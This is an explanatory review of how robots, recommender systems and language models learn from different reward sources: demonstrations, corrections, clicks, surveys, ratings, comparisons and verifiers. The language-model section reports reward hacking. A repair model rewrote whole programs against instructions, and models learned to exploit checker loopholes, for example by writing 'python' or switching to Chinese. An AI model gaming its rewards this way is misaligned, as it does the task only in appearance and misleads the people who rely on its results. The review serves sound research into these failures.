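| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system, usually 20 to 30 demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system includes corrections, but the researchers considered them impractical for flipping, so only the first two tasks test their value. There, corrections helped far more than about 170 extra demonstrations. Unlike a demonstration, which shows what to do when everything goes well, a correction starts from a mistake the robot has just made. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which adds a learned adjustment to an existing policy, also found much higher success with interventions than without. Its method exceeded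 90% success after 40 to 90 minutes of training.

Success labels matter just as much. The HIL-SERL team gave an imitation method the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of corrections, but no reward. It averaged 54% success over the ten tasks with corrections, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. Across all tasks where the team timed both methods, the imitation method took 9.6 seconds on average and HIL-SERL took 5.4. HIL-SERL discounts future rewards, so its training favors finishing sooner, whereas imitation training doesn't favor being faster than the teacher.

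Most systems don't use all the information in a correction. HIL-SERL stores the operator's movements as good examples, but *ReF-HIL* (2026) observes that taking over also signals that the robot was doing something wrong. It adds that when a rescued attempt succeeds, the learning algorithm may give some of the credit to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. The HIL-SERL paper advises against long interventions that finish the task, because these make the algorithm overestimate how well the robot is doing.

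### Moving the robot or moving the laptop

Corrections can also be evidence of what a person wants. If someone pushes the coffee robot's arm away from a laptop, the robot can infer that it should keep its distance. But the push also moves the arm away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, and the person may have intended any of these changes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports that earlier researchers reduced mistaken inferences by updating only the feature that a push changed most.

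Ngui and colleagues suggest correcting the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only a laptop, only the laptop can explain the correction. Their method, FERRET, learns from short recordings of either kind of correction.

The researchers tested it in a virtual scene with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. From robot corrections, every version learned to avoid the whole area around both objects, however many corrections the researchers supplied. From scene edits, one version learned roughly the right rule. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, but they did better on a different task, in which the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show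 whether ordinary users would know which object to move.

A designer can also ask people about one feature at a time. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), people say which of two situations better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. They can also call the two equal, for instance if the stove is off in both. After 100 such questions, a simulated arm could learn a new user's priorities with a tenth of the comparisons that other methods needed, even though those methods also started with 100 questions of their own. Twelve people then successfully used the method to teach their own preferences.

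### Three sources in one system

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and success labels on a much larger scale. Their model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the target task.

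After that, the robot practises, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses 1 point for each step and many more if it fails. A second network learns to predict the points still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 1,000 predicted steps left, and 50 steps later it has 900. That is 50 fewer than expected, so its actions in that stretch have an advantage of 50. Actions with an advantage above a threshold are tagged "positive" and the rest "negative". The model is trained on both, and in deployment it always receives the positive tag.

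Corrections always count as positive, without this calculation, on the assumption that the operator's actions are good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) copied this rule for humanoid robots in shops. Amin and colleagues warn that even experts' interventions vary in quality, and that corrections fix large mistakes but not finer points such as speed.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Three experiments give some idea of which source was responsible:

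| Task | Data in each of two rounds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 labelled attempts, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour, and over 90% success |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 labelled attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
| Assemble cardboard boxes | 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour |

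Success labels were evidently enough to improve folding, where demonstrations had already produced a competent policy. It is unclear how much of the box result came from labels and how much from corrections, because no version was tested without corrections. Output on the box task fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

### Which source for which stage

Demonstrations are most useful at the start of training. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, HIL-SERL never succeeded, so it had no successes to reward. Corrections are most useful next, while the robot still gets into situations that no demonstration covered. HIL-SERL's operators intervened less as training went on and eventually stopped. Success labels can then make the robot faster and more reliable than its teachers, as long as someone keeps checking the labels against what the robot has learned to do. Pushes,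 scene edits and questions about single features are well suited to teaching preferences that a success label leaves out, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop.

This order is partly an inference from different robots doing different tasks, because none of these studies gave each source the same amount of operator time on the same task. HIL-SERL's comparison of demonstrations with corrections did not count the hours the operator spent watching. Lee and colleagues compared human rewards with a model's on the same robot, but both were scores for outcomes. None of the studies compared a general reward model with a classifier built from five minutes of images, the choice many robot designers now face.

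## Do recommender systems do better with clicks or with survey answers?

A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos each user sees, makes far too many choices for anyone to check, whereas a person can label most of the perhaps few hundred attempts a robot arm makes in a day. The recommender relies mostly on logged behaviour such as clicks and watch time, along with labels that users volunteer, such as likes. Some platforms now also survey a small share of their users about what they have just watched.

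### From predictions to one score

To rank a set of posts, a platform first predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, like it, reply to it and so on. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), most platforms then combine these predictions mainly by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its scoring formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

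*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a later release of X's code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second of viewing, so 125 seconds of viewing count as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a gardening post and will look at it for about 10 seconds. These two terms add 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 to the post's score. A post about a celebrity's divorce has only a 2% chance of a like, but the user will look at it for a minute, so it gets 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 and ranks higher.

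The weights are hand-set guesses at how much each action reveals about what the user wants. They can be badly wrong even if every prediction is accurate.

### What a missing click means

Someone who scrolls past a video may dislike it, or they may have seen it before, learned everything they wanted from the title, or never looked at that part of the screen. An algorithm that counts every unclicked item as a rejection will therefore learn the effects of page layout along with the user's tastes.

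The effect of layout is called position bias. In a simple model, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at an item multiplied by the chance that they click after looking. Say users look at the first item 90% of the time and the tenth item 15% of the time. An article that appeals to a fifth of the people who look at it will get clicks from 18% of users if it is listed first and 3% if it is listed tenth. If the algorithm uses these rates to measure appeal, the article will tend to stay wherever it started.

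Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list that put the most downloaded songs first. A few songs got most of the downloads, and popularity varied widely between groups that had started out identical. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, poorly predicted how popular it became.

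A designer who knows how often people look at each position can correct for position by dividing the click rate by the looking rate. In the example, 18%/0.9 and 3%/0.15 both give the true 20%. The designer has to estimate the looking rates, though, such as by shuffling the order for some users and seeing how the clicks change.

Another approach, which Thorsten Joachims proposed for search engines in 2002, is to treat clicks only as relative preferences. A person who clicks on the third result has probably read and passed over the first two, so the click implies that the third is better than either of them. It implies nothing about the fourth, which the person may not have reached. The algorithm can learn from these pairs as it would from ordinary comparisons, without needing an absolute value for each click. The approach still relies on people clicking on what they want more of.

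### Star ratings have problems too

Asking people for a rating avoids guessing what a click meant, but the answers can be inconsistent. In a 2009 experiment, Xavier Amatriain and two colleagues had people rate the same films several times. Many scores changed, particularly those in the middle of the scale.

The people who rate things, and the things they choose to rate, are also unrepresentative. In 2007 Benjamin Marlin and colleagues compared ratings of randomly chosen songs with ratings that users of Yahoo's music service had volunteered. The random songs got many more low scores, presumably because people mostly play and rate music they expect to like.

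Likes and replies are just as selective. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) logged 31,536 post views by 1,023 users of X over 24 hours. The 961 likes, reposts and replies that they could analyse came from just 149 people. A system trained only on these responses would have no data on most of its users, while viewing time provides some evidence about all of them.

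### When longer sessions are worth less

Position bias is a measurement problem that enough data can fix. A deeper problem is that people sometimes do things they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

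The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. While it is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

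A session then has two parts. The reflective side is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

session value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the session is worth having. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The table shows what happens as p rises, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

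| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that tried these versions in order would see sessions double in length and then users abruptly quit. It might have no warning, because real improvements also make sessions longer. If the company kept p at 0 and made the content interesting for longer, with q = 0.875, the user would view 8 items and get a value of 8. The session log also shows 8 items at p = 0.75, where the value is only 2.

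Moreish content may also be more valuable to the user. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The best version for the user is then p = 0.5, with 6 items viewed and a value of 6. A company that maximises session length will instead choose about p = 0.9, where users view 13.6 items and get no value from the session.

The company in this model wants only to make users happy. Its mistake is to treat everything people do as evidence of what they want, so better intentions would not help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find the hidden values instead:

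- Ask users how much they had meant to watch. If they wanted 5 items and watched 9, the extra 4 imply that p is 0.8.
- Suggest a break. If many people leave as soon as the feed pauses, their impulsive side was probably keeping them there.
- Count the people who open the app as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions for fewer people suggest moreish content.
- Survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

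Two of these methods use only behaviour. They work because, in the model, a person's reflective side controls whether they open the app and whether they carry on after a break. So logged behaviour can be good evidence if the designer knows which side of the person produced it.

That knowledge can't come from the data. Someone who says they want less celebrity news but reads it happily every night may be weak-willed, or may be mistaken about what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

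*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment with two algorithms, one that recommended what people actually wanted to read and one that recommended what they wished they wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's picks and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after the second algorithm's picks, thought their time better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So even a survey question about enjoyment can favour what people want on impulse over what they wish they wanted.

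### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used each person's browser to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

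Tweets in the algorithm's feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the algorithm's feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Reading the algorithm's feed also made people feel worse about their political opponents.

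Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a usable guide to what people liked in general, but it was misleading for political tweets because people often react to political content they would rather not see.

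Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, using the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer.

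This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. Because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", many tweets tied, and the researchers tried breaking the ties in favour of tweets without hostility. That version was much less hostile than either original feed and avoided the increase in like-minded content.

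### When a reply is not approval

Epstein and colleagues ran a similar audit of X with 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others, instead of asking about individual posts. A language model identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then looked at which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted to the main feed, and whether those posts expressed the values the user cared about.

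They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302. The algorithm's promotions had a slight negative correlation with their values, at −0.150, which means the algorithm tended to select the posts that suited them less.

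The next table compares users' values with the posts they responded to and with the posts the algorithm promoted.

| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts agreed with people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did. Replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8% of the interactions were replies, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the total weight if every other interaction counted as one like. An algorithm with such weights could count angry replies as evidence that a user wants more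 of whatever makes them angry, and showing them more of it could produce more angry replies.

This is a case of misspecification, because the formula treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Epstein and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but that nobody has yet tested it causally. The figures for likes, reposts and replies come from fewer than 1,000 interactions. In a replication, the algorithm again worked against Democrats' values (−0.199), but it aligned slightly with Republicans' values (0.037).

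X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. The company gave predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X improved its feed without surveying anyone, by interpreting replies to friends differently from other replies.

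### How Meta predicts survey answers

A company that surveys its users will only ever get answers about a tiny fraction of what they see. The usual solution is a model that predicts what they would have said about the rest. In January 2026 Meta described one for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Each day Meta asks users in some randomly chosen viewing sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then reduces the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for who was asked and who replied.

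A small model learns from these answers. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of what the user will do, such as like or share the video, so in effect it learns how that behaviour relates to survey answers. Its output is added as a term in the ranking formula, which modestly boosts likely matches and moves likely mismatches down. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to find candidate videos.

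Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing interests:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the test videos were real matches. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, not much below that of the earlier rules. Always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than those rules were. The survey model is clearly more informative, although more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

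In a live test with over 10 million users, better predictions of what people would say they liked increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports that retention improved.

### Keeping rare answers from being swamped

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published more detail about its system. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EASQ. A small panel below the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" while the video plays. The panel appears only after the user has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point.

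Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of views, and users answer less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 gets a survey label. If a single network trained on everything together, records of behaviour would outnumber survey answers by more than 10,000 to one, and the answers would have almost no influence.

EASQ therefore gives the survey answers their own parameters. A large shared network turns the user's history and a candidate video into a list of numbers. Li and colleagues add a small module beside its lower layers using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that adjusts a network through a few extra parameters. Two predictors use the large network and the module together. One ranks videos by the user's likely behaviour, and the other predicts survey answers. During training, the ranking predictor's errors change the large network but not the module, while the survey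 predictor's errors change the module but not the large network. This prevents the abundant behavioural data from overwriting what the module has learned, and a few odd survey answers from disrupting the main system.

The behavioural half follows the old idea of relative preferences. It trains on pairs of videos in which the user's behaviour favoured one over the other, using the same loss that reward models use for comparisons.

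A further loss trains the ranking predictor directly on the survey answers. It adapts DPO, a method that trains language models on comparisons without a reward model. Given one video that satisfied the user and one that did not, the loss pushes the ranking predictor to widen the gap between its scores for the two. The push is stronger when this gap is narrower than the survey predictor's. Ordinary DPO measures the gap against a frozen copy of the model, which would soon be out of date in a system that learns continuously. EASQ instead uses the survey predictor, which keeps learning as new answers arrive. The app uses only the ranking predictor to choose what users see.

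Li and colleagues tested EASQ on live traffic for seven days in two parts of the product:

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

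The changes are small, but the existing system had already been tuned for a long time. In offline tests, removing the LoRA module hurt performance more than removing any other component, which supports the idea that rare answers need protection.

### Clicks and surveys in the same system

Both companies still use behaviour, but they use it to predict survey answers. This can work only because the two usually agree. Li and colleagues found that people who tapped "satisfied" had watched and interacted with that video more than their own average, and people who tapped "dissatisfied" had done so less. They present this as evidence that the survey is valid, but it is equally evidence that behaviour carries a good deal of information about satisfaction.

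Other platforms seem to have had similar experiences. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention.

In both companies' tests, satisfaction and engagement rose together. The tests show that surveys can improve a feed without reducing engagement, but they provide little evidence about the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where people spend less time on a feed that is better for them. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and a company that earns money from advertising has little reason to launch or publicise a change that makes users happier but cuts their watch time.

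Both companies also judge success partly by whether people come back. In the model, return visits are better evidence than session length, because the reflective side decides whether to return. But they are a coarse measure, since the users at p = 0 and p = 0.8 in the earlier table both keep returning, although the first gets five times as much value. A seven-day test is also too short to detect people who slowly tire of an app and delete it months later.

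### The case against surveys

With response rates under 2%, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If 1% of 1,000 satisfied viewers and 3% of 1,000 dissatisfied ones answer, the company receives 10 good reports and 30 bad ones, and concludes that only a quarter of viewers were satisfied when half were. Weighting can correct for differences the company can observe, such as age or how often someone uses the app. But it can't correct for dissatisfied viewers being more likely to answer than otherwise similar satisfied ones, because the company doesn't know how the people who didn't answer felt.

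People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be, which is partly why economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources in a mock feed. Most blamed the algorithm, though the study can't rule out that some had overstated their interest in serious news. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for an invented person. They had excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said, so the study doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

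Surveys interrupt people, which limits how often a platform can ask. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for Kuaishou's low survey rate, even though its survey panel takes one tap and doesn't stop the video. Milli and colleagues' participants answered several questions about each of twenty tweets, and the researchers could not rule out that fatigue affected the results.

The timing and wording of a survey also matter. Kuaishou asks about satisfaction while the video is still playing, because Li and colleagues say they want to capture the immediate experience. If people enjoy tempting content more in the moment and regret it afterwards, as the experiment on ideal preferences found, such a survey will share some of the bias of clicks. Asking users the next morning whether their evening was well spent might get a different answer, but that answer would be hard to trace to a particular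 video.

A recommender system can ask users less often by asking about their general priorities instead of single items. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people set how much of each basic value they wanted in their Twitter feed, then re-ranked the posts to match. Across 188 feeds, the new order agreed with the engagement-based order on about 53% of pairs of posts, while two unrelated orders would agree on 50%. Users could usually tell which of the two feeds reflected their settings, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The study did not test whether people were better off with such a feed after a month. Epstein, who worked on both this study and the audit of X, told 404 Media that feeds built on stated values could turn into "value echo chambers", where people see only what they already agree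 with.

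## Which source gives a language model the better reward?

Recommender systems depend on what their users do. The developer of a language model has more choice, and can pay people to write answers, pay them to judge answers, or write a program that checks answers.

Developers adopted these sources roughly in that order. By 2022 they usually trained a model to imitate written answers, then trained it further with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Training on automatic checks got the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024 with Tülu 3, an open model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular and that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

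Developers still use the older sources alongside automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers still help improve the company's models by choosing between responses. Anthropic also trained the model in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase. For tasks that are hard to check, some developers use rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used rubric-guided data and a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its judgement) for such tasks in DeepSeek-V4. The developers of GLM-5 set criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat and role-play.

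### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings and comparisons are hard to test against each other because most datasets contain only one of them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first head-to-head test on matched data. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then picked the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped pairs where people disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 7,118 pairs.

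Every reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training evidence | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
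| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best rating model and the best model trained on comparisons alone scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench. That gap means little, because the benchmark has 2,985 pairs and chance can easily move a score by half a point. How the comparison model used the strength of each preference made a larger difference. Weighting the loss by strength raised its score by 1.2 points, but requiring a wider margin for stronger preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2, left the score unchanged at 91.5.

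Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked better than training on either alone. Comparisons seem to capture differences that a five-point scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The extrapolation in the last row moves the model's parameters further in the direction that comparison training moved them. The researchers tried 28 distances before choosing one, so the gain from extrapolation may be partly due to chance.

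Annotators saw both responses while scoring each one, so their scores may partly reflect a comparison between the two. This may have made the scores more useful than those from people who see one response at a time.

The two kinds of reward model also suit different uses. The rating model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best comparison model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a score is meaningful only when compared with that of another response to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard training examples below a fixed standard therefore needs the rating model.

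Two later studies convert between comparisons and ratings. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from comparisons to score single answers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does the reverse, turning each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into comparisons and using the gap between two ratings as a margin. However, Wang and colleagues had found in early experiments that comparisons derived from ratings trained weaker reward models than comparisons that people made directly. The dollar amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected also record the size of a preference.

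### One label per answer

With a verifier, people don't have to judge each answer. The verifier may compare the final answer with a reference answer, run a program against a set of tests, or use another language model to check whether the answer matches the reference. A correct answer gets a label of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

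advantage = (label − average label in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

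Checking an answer against a reference takes little compute, but many tasks have no reference answer. The label also reflects only what the verifier checks. If that is just the final answer, a solution in which two mistakes cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one. *rePIRL* (2026) and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both propose to address this by inferring rewards for the reasoning itself.

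In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it when the repaired program passed its tests. The model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The new code worked, but a programmer who wanted a small correction would have had to read a whole new program.

### What verifiers get wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi find that different verifiers lean in different directions:

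- **Rule-based maths checkers** almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions they reject 42 to 65%. The cause is often notation, as when a checker treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.
- **Program tests** tend to let wrong code through. In one study, an automated attacker looked for faulty repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.
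- **Language-model judges** often accept too much. On one maths test, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon.

If these errors are random, they shrink the difference between correct and incorrect answers without reversing it. With FP as the false-positive rate and FN as the false-negative rate,

average label = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × (1 if correct, 0 if not)

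The same arithmetic applied to the coffee owner, who pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, which left 60% of the original gap. No gap remains if FP and FN add up to 1, and training favours wrong answers if they add up to more than 1.

### How label errors affect training

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. The table shows four of the results they collected.

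| Error in the labels | Score with the error | Score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels reversed on 40% of maths questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Correct answers rejected by an ordinary rule checker | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Any answer that opens with "Certainly" accepted | 64.3 | 85.6 |
| Any answer containing the word "python" accepted | 0.6 | 85.6 |

In the first row, only a fifth of the gap remained, yet Qwen2.5-7B ended less than 4 points worse. It had started at 4.8. With 50% of labels reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of labels were reversed. In code generation, false positives did more damage than false negatives that shrank the gap by the same amount.

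In the last row, the model learned that writing "python" was always rewarded, while solving the problem was rewarded only when the solution was right, so it stopped solving problems. In the same study, a loophole that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because honest answers received more reward. Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese.

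Errors that the model can't exploit do less damage. One group trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The training reward was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. Wrong reference answers are worse, at least when they match mistakes the model already makes. Replacing 10% of those answers with such mistakes lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

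### Why random rewards sometimes worked

In 2025, one team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Yet by the same formula, a model should learn nothing from a verifier that labels answers at random.

To explain this, the team argued that clipping, which limits how far one update can change each token's probability, can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards contain no information. They also argued that this model had a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

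A later study suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in its training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Another group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attributed these gains to the strength of the starting model.

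Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. Whichever explanation is right, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used a Qwen model. The result with 40% of labels reversed also comes from a Qwen model on MATH-500, but that model failed to learn when 50% were reversed, which suggests that the labels contributed to its improvement.

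### Inferring a reward from expert answers

Many tasks have plenty of good examples but no verifier. A model can imitate the examples word by word, but published answers rarely include the thinking behind them, so this trains the model to write an answer without first working it out.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning instead. Its method, RARO, raises the reward for whatever is more common in the expert answers than in the model's own, much as Ziebart and colleagues' method did for taxi routes. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can develop its own way of reasoning.

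One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers a question. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either tries to pick the one the expert wrote or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer, the policy is rewarded when the critic picks the wrong one, and each gets a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic could only guess once the policy's answers matched the expert's, and training became less stable. Accuracy on a set of maths problems was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without the tie option, and 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time.

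In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to judge answers one at a time. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the experts. The judge can be much larger than the model being trained, and the developer can discard it after training.

Both teams tested their methods on tasks that have a verifier, but they used the verifier only to measure results and to train a model for comparison.

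| Study | Task | Imitation | Inferred reward | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | Combine four numbers to make 24 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | General maths, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | General maths, 7-billion-parameter model | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
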